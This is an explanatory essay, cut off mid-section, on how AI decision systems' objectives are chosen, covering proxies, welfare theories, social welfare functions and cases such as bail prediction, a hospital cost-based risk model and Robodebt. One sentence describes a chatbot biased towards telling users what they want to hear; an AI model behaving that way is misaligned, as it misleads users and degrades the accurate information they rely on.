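# Choosing the objective of AI decision systems that affect many people's welfare

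## What a decision system's objective is and how its effects grow with use

An AI decision system is software whose outputs determine or influence what happens to individual people. Banks use such systems to decide who gets credit, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, employers to rank job applicants, and social platforms to choose what each user sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by a 2019 count, over 60% of the US population lives in places that give judges a risk score to consult when they decide on release before trial. Every such system has an *objective*, the quantity its builders designed it to maximise or minimise. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) starts from the premise that an AI system maximises one measurable quantity while the people around it want different things, so almost any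 choice of quantity produces winners and losers.

### A school with too few places

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a school that receives money to help students pass an exit exam they need to graduate. The school gathers records of students from earlier programmes, trains a model to predict which students aid will help, and uses the predictions to decide which new students to admit to the programme.

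The model's accuracy, however high, measures only how many of its predictions are right. It doesn't reflect which students get help or how much a pass is worth to each of them. For example, one student may need the diploma for an apprenticeship that starts in September, while another has a job in the family firm whether or not they pass. Rosenfeld and Xu add two problems that arise because students make their own choices. Some students will turn down the place the school offers, leaving the programme below capacity. And where places are scarce, students compete for them, which favours those who are best at looking like good prospects.

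The school's objective is the number of passes, and the number of places is a *constraint*. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the school knows about a student into a decision, such as "rank students by predicted success and admit from the top until the places run out". The *affected people* include the students who don't get a place, and they may never learn that a model ranked them.

Kasy writes the objective of a lender in the same terms. Let $X$ be what the bank knows about an applicant, $h(X)$ its decision (1 to lend, 0 to refuse), $Y$ the repayment, and $c$ the level of repayment above which a loan is worth making. The bank looks for the rule $h$ that makes the average of

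$$h(X)\cdot(Y-c)$$

as large as possible. In practice it predicts $Y$ and lends to everyone whose prediction reaches $c$. A refused applicant has $h(X)=0$ and so adds exactly zero to the sum, whether the refusal cost that person a house or nothing much. Nobody at the bank has to be callous for this to happen. The applicant's loss is just not a term in the formula.

Often the quantity in the formula is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what matters. Health systems that want to find the sickest patients commonly predict future medical spending instead. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because hospitals keep billing records, which insurers require, while nobody keeps an equally complete record of need. The textbook Foundations of Computational Agents gives other examples, such as using student ratings to measure a teacher's effectiveness and rearrests to measure the risk of reoffending.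 A system may change the proxy without changing what it stands for. The exam pass is also a proxy if the school's real concern is how its students fare afterwards.

Someone has to assign a number to an affected person's welfare before an objective can include it. This number, called a *utility*, represents one person's welfare under a given decision. In a loan example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) assigns applicants utilities of +10, −5, −1 and 0, one for each combination of the bank's decision and the applicant's repayment, and proposes that stakeholders and experts agree on such figures through discussion. Shifting or rescaling all four numbers together leaves the bank's decisions unchanged, so a utility has meaning only relative to the others and to a stated baseline.

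Health services in several countries already use explicit utilities. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gives a year of healthy life the value 1 and death the value 0, with negative values for states worse than death, and officials compare treatments by their cost per QALY. People disagree about these values. For example, most sighted people would give a year of blindness a low utility, which implies that a blind person's year is worth less than a sighted person's. According to the textbook, a society that avoids discussing such questions will still have utilities inside its AI tools, but someone else will have chosen them.

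A decision matters to a person through the difference it makes, and statisticians describe that difference with *potential outcomes*. Write $Y(1)$ for a student's result with a place in the programme and $Y(0)$ for the same student's result without one. The school sees one of the two and never both. Here is an invented class of four, with both columns filled in as no real record could have them (1 is a pass, 0 a fail):

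| Student | With a place, $Y(1)$ | Without a place, $Y(0)$ | Effect of the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Dev does worse with a place, say because the sessions replace a study group that suited him.

A model trained on past participants learns only about the first column, since everyone in its records had a place. It will rate Ana and Ben equally highly. If the school has two places and admits them, every participant passes and the programme looks perfect, although it changed the result for Ben alone. A school that admitted the students likeliest to fail without help would take Ben and Chloe. A school that admitted by the effect of the place would take Ben first and keep Dev out. Liu and colleagues set targeting by risk against targeting by effect, and they grant that there can be good reasons to put the neediest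 first even where help does less for them. (Rosenfeld and Xu leave causal effects out of their example, as a separate issue from the one they are arguing about.)

If the school gave all four a place, the *average effect* would be zero, the mean of 0, +1, 0 and −1. But Ben would gain a diploma and Dev would lose one. Dev's loss is a *counterfactual harm* because he would be worse off with the programme than without it.

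### What welfare could mean

The table counts every pass equally, but whether a pass makes a student's life go better depends on what welfare is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers use the word to mean how well a life is going for the person living it. They usually sort theories of welfare into three families.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, without their knowing they were plugged in. Most people recoil from the offer because they want to do things, not just have the impression of doing them. An engineer who accepts hedonism would record how people feel from moment to moment. For the school, that might mean asking students how they feel several times a day, during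 the programme and for some years after it. Exam results would count only insofar as they affected those feelings.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they actually get what they want, rather than just believing they do. Economists moved towards this view because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed and seem to reveal preferences. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a free drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning. The addict satisfies the craving each day but seems no better off. Some desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's life as a whole, and others count only the desires a well-informed person would have. The engineer should record different data for each version. For the simplest version, a log of choices is enough, such as which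 students accept a place. For desires about a whole life, Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) points to survey questions on life satisfaction. For informed desires, the engineer would have to find out what students want once they know what the diploma leads to, which a log of past choices doesn't show.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, usually including knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics find this elitist, and some defenders reply by counting an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it. On this view, the engineer would record facts about a person's circumstances, such as what the student now knows or whether the strain of the programme damaged the student's health. Perfectionists, a related group, hold that the items on the list are good because they involve developing human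 capacities. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which restates these theories for the design of AI, treats perfectionism as a separate, fourth family.

The choice of theory often makes little practical difference, since someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on all of them. But the measures sometimes give different results. The Happier Lives Institute notes that a high income has a larger effect on life satisfaction than on day-to-day happiness. A hiring system built around life satisfaction would therefore put a higher value on a well-paid job than a system built around day-to-day happiness.

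### Addition, correlation and feedback

One school makes perhaps a few dozen of these decisions a year. When a vendor sells the same model to thousands of schools, the model is used for far more decisions, and its effects grow in more than one way.

The simplest way a system's effects grow with use is by addition. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1 person in every 1,000. It will wrongly refuse 10 people over 10,000 decisions, and 10,000 people over 10 million. An engineer who looks only at the error rate will see no difference between the two. Benefits add up in the same way. If the system replaced clerks who wrongly refused 3 people in 1,000, it would wrongly refuse 20,000 fewer people over 10 million decisions. The choice of objective therefore matters more as use grows, but this growth doesn't favour any particular objective.

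Workday, which sells personnel software, told a US court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected using its tools during the period at issue in a discrimination case, as Law and the Workplace reported in *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). If one in 1,000 of those rejections were wrongful, that would be 1.1 million applications. The total may include rejections that did not involve AI. In November 2026 Workday told the court that it had made none of the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

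Effects too small for any one person to notice also add up. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot with a 1% bias in each interaction towards telling users what they want to hear. No single user loses much, but the supply of accurate information shrinks measurably across a population.

A decision system's effects grow through correlation when the same error affects the same people repeatedly. An applicant whom one employer misjudges can apply to another, but if that employer uses the same model, it may make the same mistake. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) calls it systemic rejection when a person is rejected everywhere they apply.

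Feedback makes a decision system's effects grow over time, because its decisions change the people and the data from which it later learns. As Kasy points out, a bank observes repayment only from people it lent to. If its model wrongly refuses a group of good borrowers, they will produce no repayment records that could correct it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the general cycle, in which a model's predictions change its surroundings, which then supply the data for retraining.

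### Five views and four questions

People have given roughly five answers to the question of what the objective should be, and the school could act on any of them.

1. A decision system should pursue the institution's own measured goal, and do it well. The school counts passes and fills its places accordingly.
2. The objective should be people's welfare, as Rosenfeld and Xu propose. The school would count what a pass is worth to each student, and would need a social welfare function, a formula for adding up gains and losses across students.
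3. Welfare should be the objective, but within a limit on harm to any one person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive rules of this kind for AI models. A strict limit would rule out a plan that costs Dev his diploma, even if the plan had the highest total.
4. Affected people should choose the objective themselves. Kasy argues for democratic control of what algorithms maximise, and of the data and computing power behind them. Students and parents would then have a binding say in what the places are for.
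5. Institutions should not make decisions this serious by predicting individuals at all. Liu and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues for the argument that such use of prediction lacks legitimacy. The school might hold a lottery, or spend the money on better teaching for everyone.

People who hold these views disagree on four questions. Can anyone measure how a decision affected a person, when only one of the potential outcomes ever happens? Do people's clicks, choices and expressions of approval show what is good for them? How much of the total gain must be given up to protect each individual? Does one system used everywhere cause a kind of harm that many separate systems with the same error rate would not?

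## The case for optimising the institution's own measured goal

The case for having a decision system pursue the institution's own measured goal rests on the institution's limited mandate. A court is responsible for whether defendants return for trial, a bank for its depositors' money, and a school for its exam results. None of them has a mandate to decide how much one person's welfare should count against another's. A school official who built a personal view on that into the software would be harder to hold to account than one who maximised exam passes.

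Outsiders can also check a measured goal. In the standard procedure Kasy describes, engineers train a model on one part of the data and estimate its average error on another. A regulator with the same data can reproduce that estimate, whereas no one can do the same for welfare without first defining it.

On this view, the people who lose out can be protected by other means. A legislature can forbid a bank to use race, a regulator can impose a constraint such as a minimum approval rate, and a government that dislikes the resulting distribution of income can tax and redistribute. Rosenfeld and Xu call a version of this position "divide and conquer", in which engineers improve prediction, policymakers work on policy, and someone combines the two later. They find it reasonable but doubt that it is enough, because research on fairness has shown that constraints alone don't guarantee equity when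 a system's effects accumulate over time. That research concerns constraints, so it does little to weaken the argument from taxation.

### Bail as a prediction problem

US judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) treated bail as a *prediction policy problem*, a decision that improves with better forecasts. The study used records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

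Courts can see whether a released defendant committed a crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have, just as the bank can't see whether applicants it refused would have repaid. Kleinberg and colleagues could get around this because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 alike. A researcher can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk as if the algorithm had jailed them, and fairly compare crimes among the remaining 80 with crimes among the strict judge's 80.

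In one simulation the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked outcomes that judges may care about beyond the predicted one, such as violent crime and racial inequity. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

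These results fit the view well because the algorithm could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime, so nobody had to decide how many nights in jail are as bad as one crime. But a city that adopted the algorithm would still have to choose between less crime, less jail and some mixture of the two, and crime data cannot settle that choice. Even if the total number of people jailed stayed the same, the algorithm would jail some people whom the judges released.

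Later studies mostly support the claim that algorithms predict better than people, but they also suggest that the simulated gains would be harder to achieve in practice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An earlier experiment had suggested that ordinary people predict reoffending as well as algorithms do. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reproduced that result under similar conditions, but found that algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was particularly large when participants weren't told immediately whether each guess was right, which is closer to a judge's situation.

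However, judges don't treat an algorithm's output purely as information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, perhaps because it protected judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* summarises another study, in which judges read descriptions of invented defendants. Adding a risk score lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. A court could therefore install a very accurate model and get neither of the simulated results. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) points out that the missing outcomes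 also make it hard to measure whether a model discriminates.

### Accuracy as a social welfare function

It is tempting to think that an institution which just predicts as accurately as it can has left value judgements to others. Rosenfeld and Xu show that it hasn't. They start from a standard social welfare function,

$$\text{welfare}(\pi; w)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,w(x)\cdot u(x,y;\pi)\,]$$

Here $x$ is what the institution knows about a person, $y$ is the truth it wants to predict, $\pi$ is the policy, $u$ is the person's utility under that policy, and $w(x)$ is the *welfare weight*, which sets how much that person's utility counts in the total. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the population. The accuracy of a model $h$ is

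$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathbb{1}\{y=h(x)\}\,]$$

where the expression in the brackets equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Four substitutions turn the welfare formula into the accuracy formula:

1. Each person's utility depends only on whether the model predicts that person correctly.
2. Everyone has the same utility function, worth 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.
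3. The prediction is itself the decision, so $\pi(x)=h(x)$.
4. Every welfare weight equals 1.

An engineer who maximises accuracy therefore accepts all four, usually without discussing them. Accuracy becomes the scarce good, and the choice of model determines who gets it.

The substitutions matter in this invented case. A clinic diagnoses 100 patients, of whom 90 have a mild complaint and 10 a dangerous one. Model A gets all the mild cases right and all the dangerous ones wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. Model B gets 75 of the mild cases and all 10 dangerous ones right, so its accuracy is 85%. A clinic that maximises accuracy buys model A. But if a correct diagnosis is worth 1 to a patient with the mild complaint and 20 to a patient with the dangerous one, model A's correct diagnoses are worth 90 in total and model B's are worth 75 + 200 = 275.

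Rosenfeld and Xu write this version by multiplying the accuracy term by each person's value $v$, which gives $\mathbb{E}[v\cdot\mathbb{1}\{y=h(x)\}]$. They warn that this is more than reweighting, because people know their own $v$ and the institution doesn't, so anyone who wants an accurate prediction has a reason to exaggerate it.

The demonstration fits better when people benefit from accurate predictions about them, as a patient does from a correct diagnosis. It fits less well when a correct prediction harms the person. A defendant whom the model correctly predicts will reoffend adds a 1 to the formula but goes to jail. For such cases, Rosenfeld and Xu let utility depend on the decision itself, so that the formula measures welfare rather than accuracy.

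A defender of measured goals could also object that anyone can redescribe an average in this way, and that a bank maximising repayment never claimed to measure its applicants' welfare. This seems partly right. Equal weights may be the best choice in many settings, and the redescription doesn't prove otherwise. But it does show that using them is a choice, so an institution can't defend the way its errors are distributed by saying "we only predict".

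### A hospital programme that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial system that picks patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health organisations apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs. The model's *label*, the quantity it learned to predict, was the next year's medical spending.

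The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically flagged patients for enrolment if their risk was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of the flagged group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

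The model forecast spending well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including distrust between patients and doctors and the barriers to care that poverty creates. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but an accurate forecast of spending would still be lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients.

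To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients whom each rated highest:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
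| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ by a few percentage points on the usual measures of performance, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles across them. A manager comparing the models on predictive performance alone could have picked any of them in good faith.

Doctors had the final say on many enrolments but corrected only a little of this. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of the risk score. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

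### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used a fixed arithmetic rule rather than a trained model, but it was still a decision system because its output put people in debt. The main account of how it worked is the overview by the Royal Commission, a public inquiry. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces that overview at length. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself, which started from 866,857 possible overpayments.

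The system compared the income recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, it spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. For example, a person might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and live on benefits for the other half. The employer would report A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the system would count A$500 of income in each fortnight of unemployment. If that was more than a recipient could earn before benefits fell, the system would calculate a debt. But the law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight.

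Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details where necessary. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove debts from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, because the savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. In the pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

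Later totals vary with the definition. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion across about 433,000 people, of whom some 381,000 faced demands to repay almost A$752 million. On the day the Commission's report was published, the Prime Minister read out its account of the scheme, which is recorded in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. By that account, Robodebt cost the government an estimated A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and it knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters.

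### Would a better target have been enough?

The natural reply is that both institutions chose bad targets. The hospital wanted to find sick people but predicted spending. The Australian government wanted to recover money that people owed but counted money it could demand. On this account, institutions should choose better targets but can still pursue a measured goal.

The reply largely succeeds for the hospital system. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to replace the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers concluded that "label biases are fixable".

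The 84% figure warrants caution because the new label included health, which the researchers also used to measure the improvement. The repaired model, like the old one, also rests on the assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. The hospital's own test would never have exposed the fault, because it compared predicted spending with actual spending, and the model predicted spending well. Researchers needed diagnoses and laboratory results to reveal the problem. This weakens the argument that a measured goal is easy to check, since it is easy to check performance against the target, but checking whether the target is the right one takes other data and somebody with a reason to look.

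Robodebt is a harder case for the reply, although the reply is partly right. A government that had aimed at debts people legally owed, minus the cost of collecting them, could not have relied on averaging, and it would have noticed that it was losing money. In that sense the government failed to pursue its own goal competently. But even if the arithmetic had been right, a recipient who owed nothing could still have spent weeks chasing payslips from a former employer. The target would not have included those weeks, however accurately it was measured, because they would have cost the government nothing.

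The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended changes beyond a better calculation. It said that the agency should design its processes primarily around recipients, that people should have a clear path to review of automated decisions, that departments should open their algorithms to independent experts, and that the government should consider a body to audit such systems. A defender of measured goals can accept all of these as constraints, but the constraints then determine much of how the system treats people, and someone has to write them with the recipients' welfare in mind.

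Legal checks were also slow to stop the Robodebt scheme when its target went wrong. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation, but the scheme went ahead without the legislative change they had called for. The Commissioner, in a passage that APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes, found that the Ombudsman, the tribunal that hears appeals and two other oversight bodies had presented no real hindrance. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, more than three years after the full launch. According to the minister responsible for government services in 2023, people eventually had A$1.7 billion in debts cancelled or refunded, with A$112 million in interest.

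## The case for making people's welfare the objective

People who want welfare to be the objective would include losses like the weeks Robodebt recipients spent looking for payslips in the formula. For each possible policy, they would assign every affected person a utility and combine the utilities into one number. The system would then choose the policy with the highest number. Rosenfeld and Xu want this to become a basic principle of machine learning, on a par with a model's ability to generalise from its training data to new cases.

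The argument starts from scarcity. When a system's output benefits people, they usually want more of it than there is, so the system decides who gets it. Economists call a policy *Pareto efficient* if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Few people object to efficiency in this sense, but there are usually many efficient policies, and they divide the benefits very differently. A system that allocates places or loans will favour some of these divisions over others, whether or not its builders thought about it.

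Suppose policy A gives Eva, Femi and Gus utilities of 9, 9 and 1, while policy B gives them 6, 6 and 4. A social welfare function can rank the two policies, but the Pareto standard can't, because Eva and Femi do better under A and Gus does better under B.

### Ways of combining utilities

| Function | Policy A (9, 9, 1) | Policy B (6, 6, 4) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 16 | A |
| Weighted sum, with a weight of 3 for Gus and 1 for the others | 21 | 24 | B |
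| Nash product | 81 | 144 | B |
| Maximin (the lowest utility) | 1 | 4 | B |
| Generalised Gini, with weights 4, 2, 1 from lowest to highest | 31 | 34 | B |
| Alpha-fair, $a=0.5$ | 14 | 13.8 | A |
| Alpha-fair, $a=2$ | −1.22 | −0.58 | B |

The plain sum expresses the utilitarian idea that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever receives it. The weighted sum, $\mathbb{E}[w(x)u(x)]$, lets a planner count some people's gains more, for example because they have low incomes. Here B overtakes A once Gus's weight exceeds 2. But the weight depends on who Gus is, regardless of how he fares. With a weight of 3 for Gus, a policy that gave Eva 1 and the other two 9 would score 37, compared with 21 for A, even though the spread of utilities is identical. A planner who uses such weights has to know in advance who deserves priority.

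The Nash product, $u_1u_2u_3$, comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and engineers use it to share capacity on telecommunications networks. It treats equal percentage gains as equally good, since doubling anyone's utility doubles the product. Moving from A to B quadruples Gus's utility and cuts Eva's and Femi's by a third each, so the product rises.

Maximin maximizes only $\min_i u_i$. Its moral basis comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality is acceptable only if it is necessary to improve the position of the worst-off.

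The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones larger weights:

$$\sum_i w_i\,u_i^{\uparrow},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>0$$

Weighting people's welfare by rank gives priority to whoever ends up worst off, so the planner doesn't need to choose the beneficiaries beforehand. The choice between A and B depends on whether the lowest rank's weight is larger than the other two weights combined.

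The alpha-fair family covers several of these views with one number, $a$:

$$W_a=\frac{1}{1-a}\sum_i u_i^{\,1-a}$$

At $a=1$, where the fraction is undefined, the formula becomes $\sum_i\log u_i$. Setting $a=0$ gives the sum, $a=1$ ranks policies exactly as the Nash product does, and the ranking approaches maximin as $a$ grows without limit. The idea is that extra welfare matters less the better off a person already is, so a small gain to someone at utility $u$ counts in proportion to $u^{-a}$. A small gain to someone at 1 therefore counts 3 times as much as the same gain to someone at 9 when $a=0.5$, 9 times as much when $a=1$, and 81 times as much when $a=2$. The choice between A and B changes at about $a=0.58$.

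*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) sets out four conditions that lead to the alpha-fair family. If everyone gains, the score must rise. Swapping two people's utilities must not change the score. People whom a choice doesn't affect must not influence how the policies are ranked. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number must not change the ranking either. Any continuous function that meets all four conditions ranks policies in the same way as some member of the alpha-fair family. The generalised Gini function fails the third condition because it weights people by rank, and the position of someone who is unaffected can change other people's ranks. For someone who doesn't mind this, the proof is no reason to choose only from the alpha-fair family.

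The paper's title refers to Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance. A decision maker imagines being one of the people affected, without knowing which one, and picks the policy that looks best from that position. Heidari and colleagues formalize this as the expected utility of a randomly chosen person who dislikes risk. Rawls used the experiment to argue for giving priority to the worst-off, so the veil alone doesn't determine the value of $a$.

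### Maximin and the single worst-off person

Heidari and colleagues give an example in which one model provides each of five people with a benefit of 0.8, while another provides 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Four people would do better under the second model and the fifth would lose only 0.02, but the first scores better on a measure of inequality. Maximin, which compares only the benefit to the worst-off person, also ranks the first model higher, and would do so even if a million people gained from the second.

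This seems a decisive objection to maximin as a general rule, but not to giving the worst-off strong priority. In the alpha-fair family the unequal model stays ahead until $a$ reaches about 65, far beyond the values in the table. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe another compromise, which puts a limit on the priority:

$$W_\Delta=(n-1)\Delta+\sum_i\max\{u_i-\Delta,\;u_{\min}\}$$

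Anyone whose utility is within $\Delta$ of the lowest counts as if they were at the lowest, so the only way to improve the score on their behalf is to raise the minimum. Above that band, gains count one for one. B scores higher than A once $\Delta$ exceeds 3.5. The drawback is that the second-worst-off person can fall towards the bottom of the band without affecting the score.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

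These calculations assume that a 4 for Gus represents as much welfare as a 4 for Eva. Suppose a researcher measures Gus's welfare on a scale ten times as fine, so that his utilities become 10 under A and 40 under B. B now has the higher sum, 52 to 28, and A has the higher minimum, 9 to 6. The new scale has reversed both rankings without any change in Gus's welfare.

The product is still higher under B, at 1,440 against 810, because the new scale multiplies both figures by ten. However, it depends on where zero lies. If everyone's utility rises by 10 under both policies, the product becomes higher under A, at 3,971 against 3,584, while the sum and the minimum rank the policies as before. A planner who uses the product needs a meaningful zero, such as what each person would have without any agreement. Alpha-fair functions with $a$ above 0, other than $a=1$, need both a meaningful zero and a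 common unit.

Economists have tried to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. *What is the General Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) describes how they retreated to Pareto efficiency in the 1930s and 1940s, which left them with little to say about real policies, since nearly all of these make someone worse off. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks then proposed approving a policy if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they ever did. Cost-benefit analysis still works this way when it adds up what people would pay for a change. But rich people can pay more, so the method gives their welfare more weight. It may recommend, for instance, moving police from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one.

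Manski's history suggests that institutions that refuse to compare people's welfare end up comparing it by some other measure, usually money. The objection to comparing welfare still applies to totals that look precise. If a decision depends on whether Gus's utility should have been 3 instead of 4, the planner doesn't know which policy is better. Measuring each person's utility is also difficult.

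### Choosing the weights

Somebody must also choose the weights, or the value of $a$. In an earlier paper, *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization* (2021), Chen and Hooker concede that any particular $a$ is hard to justify to the people affected. They think $\Delta$ is easier to justify, because a loan officer can say how far behind an applicant has to be to count as disadvantaged.

Manski worries more generally that economists who want to express society's values mostly have to guess at the welfare function, and that they choose it partly for mathematical convenience. He warns that some pick one that supports a conclusion they already favour. He adds that the usual formulas leave out what people care about beyond their own outcomes. For example, people may have views about inequality itself, or think some actions are wrong whatever the consequences.

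As a defender can point out, maximising accuracy involves weights too, but that doesn't show that the planner's weights are any better. A planner can try several values and see whether the decision changes. Everyone who accepts the utilities and an $a$ above 0.58 can agree on B over A without settling on an exact value. Researchers can also work out which weights existing policies imply, and some people would let those affected choose the weights.

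### From a formula to a decision

Chen and Hooker describe two ways of building a welfare function into a machine-learning system. With *post-processing*, engineers train a model purely for accuracy, then use its predictions in a separate calculation to find the decisions with the highest welfare. With *in-processing*, they change the training so that the model minimises its prediction error minus $\lambda$ times welfare, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to welfare. Heidari and colleagues use a variant in which the model minimises error while keeping welfare at or above a set minimum. In their experiments, raising this minimum reduced accuracy and consistently narrowed the gaps between social groups in false positive and false negative rates.

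For post-processing in a bank, Chen and Hooker define an applicant's utility as the loan size times the predicted probability of repayment. In an invented example, a bank has $100 to lend and two applicants who each want all of it. One has a 0.9 probability of repaying and the other has 0.6.

| The bank maximises | Loan to the safer applicant | Loan to the riskier applicant | Their utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
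| The sum | $100 | $0 | 90 and 0 |
| The product | $50 | $50 | 45 and 30 |
| The minimum | $40 | $60 | 36 and 36 |

Maximin gives the larger loan to the applicant who is more likely to default, because that applicant needs more money to reach the same expected utility. This looks perverse, and the definition of utility is partly responsible because it counts a default as zero, the same as getting no loan. Yet Chen and Hooker call defaults devastating to home buyers. If a default hurt the borrower more than one and a half times as much as a repaid loan helped, the riskier applicant would be better off with no loan, and maximin wouldn't offer one.

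Chen and Hooker tried the approach on German credit records of 1,000 people, with randomly generated loan requests. Maximising the sum of utilities gave older applicants a larger share of the money they requested than younger applicants. Maximising the product made the shares more equal without an explicit rule to protect younger applicants, but it lowered the overall share of requests funded. The test was small and Chen and Hooker assumed the utilities, so it shows that the method runs but not that borrowers would gain.

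The same functions can guide a system that answers questions. In *When to Ask a Question* (2026), Park, Donahue and Raghavan model a chat assistant that can either guess a user's preferences, say for a holiday itinerary, or ask about them. A correct guess is worth 1 to the user, while asking about a preference is worth 0 because the trouble of answering cancels the benefit. Users belong to two groups with opposite tastes, though each user sometimes departs from their group's taste.

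Suppose there are 10 preferences, 80% of users belong to the larger group, and people depart from their group's taste 10% of the time. If an assistant asks nothing and assumes everyone has majority tastes, average utility is 9 in the larger group, 1 in the smaller group, and 7.40 over all users. If it asks one question and guesses the rest from the answer, both groups average 7.38. A planner who maximises the sum would have it ask nothing, for a gain of 0.02 per user, while a planner with almost any concern for the smaller group would have it ask the question. Park and colleagues find more generally that a planner who dislikes inequality has the assistant ask more.

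### Prospects and results

In the chat example, each group's utility was an average over many possible users. When outcomes involve chance, a planner must decide whether to apply the welfare function before or after averaging.

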